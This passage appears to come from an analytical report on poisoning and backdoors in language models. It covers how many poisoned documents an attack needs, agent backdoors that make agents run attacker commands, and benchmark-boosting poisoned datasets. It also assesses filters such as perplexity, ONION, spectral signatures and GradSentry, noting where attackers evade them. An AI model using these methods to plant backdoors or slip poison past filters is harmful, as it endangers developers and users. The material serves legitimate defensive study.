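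In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned the German backdoor from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for backdoors in fine-tuned agents. Adding clean data did not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples, and when that number was close to the threshold, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the random seed.

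### Limits of the result

The main experiment tested a very simple behaviour in fairly small models. Reflection AI's Beam has almost 40 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

Documents may also be the wrong unit to count. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the researchers didn't compare long ones with short ones. If the total number of tokens matters instead, an attacker using 50-token comments would need about 8,400 of them to match the 250 documents. Anthropic makes the related point that an attacker who could guarantee getting one page into a corpus could make that page longer.

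Clean training after the poisoning weakened the backdoors by varying amounts. In Pythia, further clean pretraining slowly reduced the success rate of the German backdoor. How quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they tried too few mixtures to explain why. In one test, clean training also made the backdoor harder to notice, because the model stopped reacting to strings that only resembled the trigger.

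Clean fine-tuning could do more to weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the success rate to almost zero. They also trained against the German backdoor directly, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to below 30%, and a larger set reduced Pythia's to almost zero. This direct correction is weak evidence about ordinary post-training, because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't write examples against it.

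Other studies of clean post-training have had mixed results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived both fine-tuning and preference training, so developers can't count on post-training to remove a backdoor when a filter misses the poisoned samples.

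### The recall a filter would need

Suppose that an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus, and that a filter removes poisoned documents with recall *r*. The number that must reach the filter is then, on average,

$$N=\frac{250}{1-r}$$

| Recall | Poisoned documents that must reach the filter | Tokens, at 1,680 per document |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 420,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 4.2 million |
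| 99% | 25,000 | 42 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 420 million |

Each time the share of poison that a filter misses falls tenfold, an attacker has to post ten times as many documents, so a filter can be useful well before it is perfect. One person could write 250 documents by hand, but 25,000 would require automation and probably many websites, which would give people more chances to notice the campaign. If about one comment in ten reached the corpus, as Graf and colleagues estimated for well-chosen pages, an attacker facing a filter with 99% recall would have to post about 260,000 comments. At 99.9% recall, the attacker would need about 2.6 million, which is still fewer than the number of articles the Pravda network published in a year.

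The recall a filter needs depends on how many poisoned documents reach it, which the developer usually won't know. To let through only 100, too few for the attack to work in the experiment, the filter needs a recall of 99% if 10,000 poisoned documents reach it and 99.99% if a million do.

The formula also uses one recall figure for every attack. Documents from one attack tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter that caught 99% of the poison in a varied test set could still miss every document in a new attack, and then the attacker would need only 250 documents. Attackers can also test their text against any published filter. I would therefore trust a filter's lowest recall across a range of attacks more than its average.

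*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, makes a similar calculation for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. It concludes that an attacker would need 29 million poisoned tokens against a filter with 99% recall and 287 million against one with 99.9%. However, it assumes 1,150 tokens per document, while Souly and colleagues give 1,680, so the correct totals are 42 million and 420 million. The figure of 1,150 may come from adding characters to tokens, since the documents averaged about 500 characters of normal text and 650 tokens of gibberish.

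The correction adds 46% to the totals, but the poison is still only 0.00042% of the corpus in the harder case. A much bigger uncertainty is whether 250 documents would still be enough, because the imagined corpus is almost 400 times as large as the largest one in the experiment. Banerjee and Aarne also assume for simplicity that the filter never removes clean text, though they note that real filters remove a lot of it. Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would remove 10 billion clean tokens from this developer's corpus.

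### A backdoor in an agent

An agent that runs an attacker's commands on someone's computer can do more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent do this. They pretrained models of three sizes on a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then gave each model clean post-training. The 92.7% success rate in the Chinese news report comes from this study and counts a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The table also gives the success rate for single attempts.

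| Model size (parameters) | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

These are averages over three training runs that differed a lot. For the middle size, success in any of 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The table covers a trigger made of ordinary text that could come up in a user's own request. With a rare string instead, the largest model succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in 32 attempts.

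Hu and colleagues doubt that data filtering alone can stop this attack. They argue that the poison makes up so little of the corpus, and works so much better in larger models, that a filter would need almost perfect recall. Their most effective poison also looked like ordinary prose, without the chat formatting that a filter could search for. When the trigger was ordinary too, the documents contained no unusual string to detect. Hu and colleagues still recommend favouring trusted sources, but they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, for example by limiting its permissions or asking a person to confirm risky actions.

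Their point about ordinary prose seems strong to me, but their results give less support to the claim about recall. Given the size of their documents, 0.1% of the corpus is about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. They also trained the largest model with less poison, using the rare trigger. The rate of success in at least one of 32 attempts fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01%, and was 1.4% with 0.0005% (2,500 documents). A filter with only 90% recall would have reduced the poison from 0.1% to 0.01%.

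There are reasons not to rely too much on this. The researchers trained only one model at each lower rate and didn't repeat the test with the more effective trigger. Even a 1% success rate could be serious if millions of people used the agent. A filter also may not reach even 90% recall on poison that looks like ordinary text.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The agent backdoor worked better in larger models, but Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of a planted brand preference from larger models than from smaller ones. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways.

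One likely reason is that fine-tuning affected each behaviour differently. Before fine-tuning, the largest model in the agent experiment produced the attacker's command for 30.2% of prompts in 32 attempts, and afterwards for 92.0%. The pretrained model hadn't yet learned the test's chat format, and during clean fine-tuning it learned both that format and how to write commands. The brand preference required no new skill, so fine-tuning could do little to strengthen it and could weaken it.

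The trigger's rarity in clean examples may also help a backdoor last, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary chat examples rarely compare Citroën with Renault either. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but they didn't test this.

Unlike the brand experiment, the agent experiment used the same 100 billion training tokens for every model, so the smallest model had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Some of the apparent effect of model size could come from this difference in tokens per parameter.

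Model size made little difference to whether the gibberish backdoor succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found a clear increase in vulnerability with size only for the backdoor that repeated the prompt, so it seems too early to say that larger models are easier to poison in general. A better test would plant both a backdoor and a brand preference in the same models, then give them all the same post-training.

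### What ordinary benchmarks miss

Standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that got past the filter, because their questions don't contain the trigger. In the agent experiment, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The German backdoor changed Pythia's scores on eight benchmarks by no more than one percentage point.

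Benchmarks can also miss poison that needs no trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). Amplyfi (2025), a market-intelligence company, puts the amount at 0.001% of the training data. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. A benchmark samples a wide range of medical knowledge, so a model can repeat false claims about a few treatments without losing many points.

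Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. This can catch a false answer even if nobody has found the document that caused it, but only if the database covers the subject.

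## Filters that look for odd text or high loss

A developer who doesn't know an attacker's trigger can still search the training data for text that looks out of place, such as a made-up word in the middle of a recipe or an answer that contradicts its question. A language model assigns a low probability to such text, so the developer can use one to rank the samples by probability and remove the least probable.

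### Perplexity

The usual measure of oddness is perplexity. For a text of *n* words, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

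Suppose a model assigns the four words in "The tram was late" probabilities of 1/5, 1/100, 1/2 and 1/10. Their product is 1/10,000, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. An attacker then adds a made-up word, giving "The quomple tram was late". If the model assigns the new word a probability of one in a million and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to the fifth root of 10 billion, which is 100.

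One odd word raises perplexity much less in a long text. In a 700-word article with a perplexity of 20, the same word would raise it only to about 20.3. A perplexity filter should therefore catch the documents in the 250-document experiment, which each contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, but it could easily miss a page with a single strange word.

### Deleting one word at a time

In 2021, Qi and colleagues proposed ONION, a method that looks for the odd word itself. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) traces the idea to the fact that inserting a meaningless word at random sharply raises a text's perplexity. A small language model, usually a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, first scores the whole text. ONION then deletes each word in turn and scores what is left. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) gives the suspicion score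 of word *i* as

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. If the score exceeds a threshold, ONION treats the word as a possible trigger and removes it.

Deleting the made-up word from the tram sentence lowers its perplexity from 100 to 10, so the word scores 90. Deleting "late" instead raises the perplexity to about 178, so "late" scores about −78.

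Qi and colleagues designed ONION to clean the inputs to a finished model, but researchers also use it to search datasets. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) did this with a threshold of 0, which flags any word whose removal makes the text easier to predict. That could include an unusual surname or a technical term. A higher threshold would flag fewer of these words, but scores shrink as texts get longer, and the made-up word in the 700-word article would score only about 0.3. Rescoring that article with each word deleted in turn would also take about 700 times as much computing as scoring it once. ONION therefore suits short fine-tuning examples much better than web pages.

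ONION also depends on the attacker choosing an odd word. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) tested it on an attack that kept the structure of the sentence intact, and it missed far more poisoned samples than it found. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it against newer attacks on models that sort news articles by topic. After ONION had cleaned the inputs, two of the attacks still succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. A third attack's success rate varied widely by model, from 26 to 50% on the news articles and from 2 to 50% on a set of short questions.

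### High-loss filtering

A fine-tuning example usually has an instruction and an answer, and each can look normal even when the two don't match. For example, a review that praises a film can contain no odd words but be wrongly labeled "negative". High-loss filtering, which Wan and colleagues described in 2023, looks for this kind of mismatch.

The developer first fine-tunes a model on the whole dataset, including any poison, then measures the model's loss on each sample. For an answer of *m* tokens, the loss is

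$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln P(a_j\mid \text{instruction},\,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

A sample's loss is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, given the instruction. The developer removes the samples with the highest loss, on the theory that an attacker's wrong answers are hard for the model to fit.

When poison is rare, removing the 5% of samples with the highest loss removes about 5% of the clean data, however much poison it catches. The lost samples would include some ordinary labelling mistakes, which are worth removing, but also hard maths problems and answers on subjects with few other examples, which a developer may particularly want to keep.

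### Poisoned data that raises benchmark scores

ONION and high-loss filtering both assume that poisoned samples are harder to predict than clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of attacks for which this assumption is wrong.

Developers look for training sets that raise their benchmark scores. In a BenchDoor attack, someone publishes a dataset that raises the score but also contains backdoor samples. In the simplest version, the attacker does not change the benchmark. In other versions, the attacker also writes the test questions, and the developer may train on those questions or on reworded copies.

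The researchers tried three tasks. In MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, parentheses around the option letters triggered the model to choose the first option. In a task that classifies tweets as positive or negative, any text about AI triggered the answer "negative". In FalseReject, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, the backdoor made the model refuse people who asked about preventing self-harm or drug overdoses. Poisoned samples made up 5% of the training set for MMLU, 10% for the tweet task and 2% for FalseReject.

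Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models with about 3 and 4 billion parameters. In all 30 combinations of task, model and version, each run only once, the benchmark score rose and the backdoor worked on 82 to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger. In the simplest version, the score rose by 2 to 37 percentage points. In the 10,000-example tweet dataset, 100 poisoned samples were enough for the backdoor to work at least 99% of the time in one model. When the researchers poisoned preference training instead, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

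They then tested whether a perplexity filter or a loss filter could find the poison, comparing poisoned samples with an equal number of clean ones.

| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC, perplexity | Poison caught by perplexity | AUROC, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% | 0.029 |
| Tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% | 0.000 |
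| Harmless requests | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% | 0.000 |

The fifth column allows a false-positive rate of up to 5%. Flagging 5% of samples at random would have caught about 5% of the poison, so the perplexity filter did worse than chance on every task. The loss filter did even worse. An AUROC that rounds to 0.000 means a poisoned sample had a higher loss than a clean one in fewer than one in 2,000 comparisons.

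Perplexity filtering failed because the triggers were ordinary. Many exams put option letters in parentheses, and a topic isn't an odd string. The samples for the AI topic were also generated text, while the clean samples were real tweets. The gap in perplexity between 59 and 233 may reflect the difference between tidy machine-written prose and tweets more than the backdoor. Perplexity also varies a lot among the clean samples, so a filter with one threshold for a mixture of all three datasets would delete mostly tweets and hardly any exam questions.

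High-loss filtering failed because Wu and colleagues measured the loss after the model had gone through the poisoned data twice and learned the backdoor. By then the poisoned answers were easier to predict than the real ones, since the answer for any text about AI was "negative", while the mood of a real tweet can be hard to judge. A model that has learned a backdoor will tend to predict the attacker's answers well, so this problem probably affects most successful backdoors. Loss might be more useful early in training, because every poisoned answer was wrong for its question and should have a high loss under a model that hasn't yet learned the backdoor.

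### Reversing the filter

A detector with an AUROC far below 0.5 is more useful than one at 0.5, because it consistently ranks samples in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking turns an AUROC of *x* into 1 − *x*. The loss test would then score 0.971 on the exam questions and 1.000 on the other two tasks. Perplexity would score 0.902 on the tweets and 0.916 on the harmless requests, but only 0.586 on the exam questions, which is close to guessing. Wu and colleagues say that filtering in the opposite direction may help.

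Removing the samples with the lowest loss would probably filter out most of the poison in these datasets. In the tweet training set, 1,000 of the 10,000 samples were poisoned, so removing the tenth with the lowest loss should have caught nearly all of them and few clean ones. But a developer wouldn't know that a tenth was the right share, or that the dataset contained any poison. On a clean dataset of the same size, the same rule would delete 1,000 good samples.

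Those would be the examples the model fits best, such as short answers, standard formats and tweets with an obvious mood. A low-loss filter could also remove proper refusals. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, often in stock phrases, and the poisoned refusals in FalseReject could look much the same. The clean examples written for that task all had helpful answers, so the loss test may partly have separated refusals of any kind from helpful answers. A dataset with many proper refusals would be a harder test.

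Reversing the perplexity filter would remove conventional, polished writing and keep slang and typos. Developers often fine-tune on machine-written examples, and low perplexity would hardly distinguish poisoned samples from the rest there.

The developer also has to decide whether to remove high-perplexity or low-perplexity text without knowing the attack. A made-up word raises perplexity, while the samples with the topic triggers had low perplexity. Cutting 5% from each end would remove about 10% of the clean data, and an attacker could still write samples with mid-range perplexity. In a pretraining corpus, the most predictable 5% would probably include many licences, standard notices and famous quotations. Some newer filters examine the model's gradients or internal representations instead of relying on a single probability score.

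Rewriting samples is an alternative to deleting them, and *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* describes one method, which translates text into another language and back. When Wu and colleagues had three language models reword their exam questions, rare words and invisible characters almost never survived, much as in Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing test. But the parentheses always survived, and the AI topic survived in more than 99% of cases. Models trained on the reworded questions still showed these two backdoors more than 99% of the time.

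### Anomaly detectors and a model as judge

More elaborate filters did little better on a different kind of poison. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied companies that fine-tune models on examples submitted by users. In their attack, which uses no secret trigger, an attacker submits examples that make the finished model more likely to reveal other users' questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions that one model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%.

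The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary maths examples and tested three anomaly detectors, which are programs that learn what typical text looks like and flag exceptions. They ran each detector on the instructions, the answers and both together. They set each detector to flag 2% of the examples, which is about the share that was poisoned. A real developer wouldn't know that share. They also asked a language model to judge whether each example was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy. The table shows each filter's best result. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

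| Filter | Text checked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Answers | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| DATE | Instructions | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| SIK | Answers | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Language model as judge | Both | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

Five of the ten set-ups found no poison. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.02, so SIK and the judge were no better than chance.

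CVDD did much better than chance. Judging by its figures, it caught about 38 of 98 distinct poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 65 clean ones. Used as a filter, it would still have left about 60 poisoned examples in the data, and 50 were enough to more than triple the leak in one model.

DATE's recall of 40% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, and the published figures imply that DATE found two of the roughly five distinct poisoned instructions that remained. If so, the 100 poisoned examples shared about five instructions, and counting repeated instructions might have exposed them. An attacker could avoid detection by varying the wording, and counting could also flag harmless examples, because honest users often ask for the same thing.

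The judge had little reason to flag the poisoned examples, because they were fluent, harmless and about maths. In another version of the attack, the attacker wrote only the prompts and a hosted chatbot wrote the replies. This version was less effective, and the same model reproduced 3.5% of the questions. But it would be even harder to spot by looking for odd answers, because the chatbot had written them.

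### Vetting a dataset from someone else

A poisoned fine-tuning dataset can bias a model's answers, and it can also create a security risk. In *Trained to betray*, an article about coding agents, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution, where an attacker's code runs on someone else's computer.

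Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware scanning as one of the first defences against code hidden in model files. It calls a backdoor in the model's weights a subtler problem, because the model has learned a behaviour and the file need not contain any malicious code. Similarly, a malware scanner might find a malicious script in a downloaded dataset, but it wouldn't flag a thousand texts about AI labelled "negative".

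Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that a developer can sort all 10,000 or 20,000 examples by format and topic, then compare the answers within each group. In the poisoned exam data, the first option was always the answer when the option letters were in parentheses, which a simple count would reveal. A count by topic could expose the poisoned texts about AI, but only if the developer or the sorting program treated AI as a separate category. These checks look easy partly because Wu and colleagues published their triggers, and detecting a different attack might require a grouping that nobody thinks to try.

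A higher benchmark score is no evidence that a dataset is safe, because every BenchDoor dataset raised the score. Knowing who supplied each example would be more useful. A company that collects data from users could limit how many examples it accepts from each account, so an attacker who needed 50 would have to use several accounts. It could also keep a record of contributors, which would serve the same purpose as the web addresses that GB/T 45652 requires developers to record.

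## Filters that read a model's internal response

A developer can look at how a model that trains on a dataset groups the samples, instead of sorting them by format or topic. Each layer of a neural network turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts the network processes similarly get similar vectors. The vectors of poisoned samples can therefore form a distinct group even when each sample reads normally.

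Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tested activation clustering on film reviews. They added the same signature to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. A model trained on this data classifies an ordinary bad review as negative because of its complaints, but it classifies a poisoned review as negative because of the signature, despite the praise. The researchers found that activations from the two kinds of review formed separate clusters in the network's last hidden layer.

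### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on the same idea for image classifiers. They argue that training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger alone predicts the attacker's label so well. Clean and poisoned images overlapped too much to separate in the raw pixels, but they were separable in the network's later layers.

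The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the samples with one label and record each sample's vector from a late layer.
3. Subtract the average of these vectors from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most.
5. Score each sample by how far it lies along that direction, squared.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain from scratch.

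If *R*(*x*ᵢ) is the vector for sample *i*, *R̂* is the average and *v* is the direction of greatest variation, the score is

$$\tau_i=\left((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\right)^2$$

Suppose four clean samples have the vectors (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a poisoned one has (10, 0). The average is (2, 0), and the vectors vary most in the first number. Subtracting the average and squaring the first number gives scores of 4, 4, 1 and 9 for the clean samples and 64 for the poisoned one.

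The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, and the filter usually removed all or nearly all of them. In its worst result on the main network, the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images, but retraining reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. That is close to the 1.2% rate for a network trained without poisoned images.

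The developer has to guess the largest number of poisoned samples a label might contain. The filter then removes 1.5 times that number from every label, because the developer doesn't know which one the attacker chose. With a guess of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the 10 labels, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean data. The image classifiers still kept their accuracy of about 92 to 93%.

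Rare poison is harder to find this way because a few samples barely change the direction of greatest variation. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned vectors are at least this far apart:

$$\text{distance}\geq s\sqrt{\frac{6}{\varepsilon}}$$

Here ε is the share of the label's examples that are poisoned, and *s* is a limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. At 5% poison the required distance is about 11 standard deviations, and at 0.1% it is about 77. The method can succeed with less separation, but the proof does not guarantee it.

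Later work still depends on labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which revisits the method for models of computer code, also describes calculating a separate average for each label.

### Clustering the vectors

Chen and colleagues also split the samples by label, but then sorted each label's vectors into two clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. In their experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned samples were in a different cluster from the clean ones.

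K-means finds two clusters whether or not the data contains any poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also points out, so the developer needs a further test. One is to compare the clusters' sizes, since clean data tended to split roughly in half while poison formed a small cluster. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The most direct is to retrain without one cluster and see how the new model labels the removed examples. If it classifies most of the removed "negative" reviews as positive, they were probably poisoned. All this assumes that the attacker poisoned less than half of the examples with that label.

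*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduces CUBE, which trains a small language model on the suspect data and compresses each sample's vector to ten numbers. It then groups the samples with an algorithm that finds dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. For each label, CUBE keeps the largest cluster and deletes everything else. The method therefore assumes that the clean samples with a given label form one cluster and outnumber the poisoned ones.

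The researchers poisoned 10% of three text-classification datasets. CUBE could find triggers that contain no odd word, such as a sentence structure or a writing style. ONION, the filter that deletes surprising words, did almost nothing against these triggers. On news articles, CUBE cut the success rate of the sentence-structure attack from 98% to 6% and that of the style attack from 82% to 5%. On a hate-speech dataset, the success rates of three attacks fell to about 10% or less after CUBE filtered the data, but a fourth attack, which used rare words, still succeeded 100% of the time, so the clusters evidently don't always separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

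### Why free text is harder

These methods suit classification datasets because the attacker usually picks one target label, so the poisoned samples are grouped with clean samples that have a lot in common. The examples used to fine-tune a chatbot have no such labels, and almost every answer is different. Clean examples can form many clusters, such as recipes, maths problems and translations, so a rule that keeps only the largest cluster would delete a lot of good data.

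Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, measured this on datasets of questions with free-text answers. CUBE found every poisoned example, but its published scores imply that it also deleted about 2,000 of the 4,500 clean examples in one dataset.

Their own filter, GraCeFul, replaces the vectors with gradients. A sample's gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each model weight that would most quickly make the sample's answer more likely. GraCeFul calculates this for the model's last layer before fine-tuning begins, so the developer doesn't have to train on poisoned samples first. It compresses each gradient to 32 numbers, sorts the samples into two clusters and deletes the smaller one. This requires no labels, but it still assumes that some samples are poisoned and that they are the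 minority.

### GradSentry

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each sample from its own gradient alone, without using clusters. The weights in a model's last layer form a table, or matrix, with a row for each token in the vocabulary, and the gradient is a matrix of the same shape. GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns.

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns when the patterns don't overlap. GradSentry calculates the 16 largest, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and turns them into shares that add up to 1:

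$$p_j=\frac{\max(\sigma_j,10^{-12})}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\max(\sigma_l,10^{-12})},\qquad k=16$$

The tiny number prevents errors when a singular value is zero. The score is the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its largest possible value:

$$\bar{H}=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\log p_j$$

With three singular values, the shares (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have an entropy of about 0.64, which is low because one pattern dominates. The more even shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) have an entropy of about 1.09. Dividing each entropy by the maximum for three values, log 3 or about 1.10, gives final scores of about 0.58 and 0.99.

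Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned samples tended to score higher. They suggest this is because a clean sample mostly reinforces patterns the model already has, while a poisoned one requires the model to learn both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output, which spreads the sample's gradient over more patterns.

Choosing the threshold doesn't require any examples labelled as poisoned. The program draws a smooth curve of how many samples have each score, finds the peaks nearest to 0 and 1, and puts the threshold at the lowest point between them. If it finds no clear pair of peaks, it uses 0.7, which the researchers chose from experience. The best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80 across the models they tried, so 0.7 won't suit all of them.

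### Results on question answering

The main tests used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples each. They covered four attacks. Three used inserted words or a sentence as the trigger, and the fourth used a biblical writing style. In all four, the poisoned answers ended with an invitation to click a malicious link. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the data.

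All columns except the last cover the 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the last comes from a separate test on the four datasets with no poison added. Clean-task accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the fine-tuned model answered exactly right. CleanGen works while the model writes its answers, so it removes no training data.

| Defence | Poison found | Highest remaining attack success | Average clean-task accuracy | Clean examples removed from unpoisoned data |
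|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 63.1% | – |
| ONION | – | 99.3% | 49.2% | – |
| CleanGen | – | 0.3% | 35.4% | – |
| CUBE | 98.2–100% | 0% | 61.2% | 26.6% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5–100% | 0.3% | 62.4% | 20.6% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 0% | 63.0% | 2.8% |

CUBE, GraCeFul and GradSentry all stopped these attacks almost completely, so GradSentry's main advantage is that it deletes less clean data. Finding every poisoned sample made no visible difference here. GraCeFul missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned examples in one dataset, and the backdoor still never worked.

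The last column matters most to a developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned. GraCeFul always deletes the smaller of its two clusters, so it removed 48% of one clean dataset. GradSentry removed 0.06% of the examples in two clean datasets and 0.6% in a third, but 10.6% in WebQA, a set of web-search questions. When WebQA did contain poison, nearly half of the examples GradSentry removed were clean.

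GradSentry also found all the poison when Zhao and colleagues varied its share from 1% to 90%. Once poison is the majority, a method that deletes the smaller cluster will tend to delete the clean data. Results were similar when the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. On one dataset, they saw the same difference in scores in six other models with 6 to 9 billion parameters.

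### Whether the score measures answer length

The paper's own formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation for these results. For an answer of *m* tokens, the gradient of the last layer is

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{t=1}^{m}(p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}$$

where *p*ₜ is the model's prediction for token *t*, *e* marks the correct token and *h*ₜ is the vector the model used to make the prediction. Each token adds one column multiplied by one row, so an answer of *m* tokens has at most *m* singular values above zero. Its score therefore can't exceed log *m* / log 16, apart from a negligible amount due to the tiny number in the formula. The limit is 0.25 for two tokens and 0.5 for four. An answer needs at least seven tokens to score above 0.7.

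Many answers in these datasets are just a name or a short phrase, and every attack lengthened the answer by adding the same ending. GradSentry may therefore be detecting long answers as much as backdoors. This assumes the researchers calculated the loss on the answer alone, as developers usually do in fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues also tested GradSentry against attackers who know how it works and write poisoned examples that look more like ordinary ones. It still caught every poisoned example, and the backdoor never worked after filtering. But these examples kept the malicious ending, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of length. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead choose examples to lower the score, but they didn't test this.

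A better test would use attacks that leave the answer's length unchanged. In the BenchDoor dataset of exam questions, for example, clean and poisoned answers both consist of an option letter. Even with an end marker as a second token, no answer could score above 0.25, so clean and poisoned scores could not differ by much. The filter could also delete much of a dataset of clean essays or programs, since these might all score high.

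### Cost and use on a pretraining corpus

For each sample, GradSentry runs the model forwards to get the prediction and backwards to get the gradient. This took 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample on a high-end graphics processor, or about 1.5 to 3.5 minutes per dataset. CUBE and GraCeFul took longer on every dataset.

The methods differ more clearly in how much memory they need. The last layer of Llama-2-7B has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so even the part of the gradient that GradSentry keeps contains about 2 million numbers per sample. GradSentry can discard them after calculating the sample's score. GraCeFul has to hold the gradients for all the samples while it compresses them, which is about 10 billion numbers for 5,000 samples, and then compare the samples with each other. For the 9.8 billion documents left after Olmo 3's deduplication, it would have to hold about 20 quadrillion numbers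 and then compare roughly 48 quintillion pairs of documents.

GradSentry's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of samples. At 20 to 50 milliseconds each, 9.8 billion documents would take one processor about 6 to 16 years. Web pages are usually much longer than these questions and answers. If each page took ten times as long, a thousand processors could finish in three to eight weeks, which is expensive but possible for a large developer.

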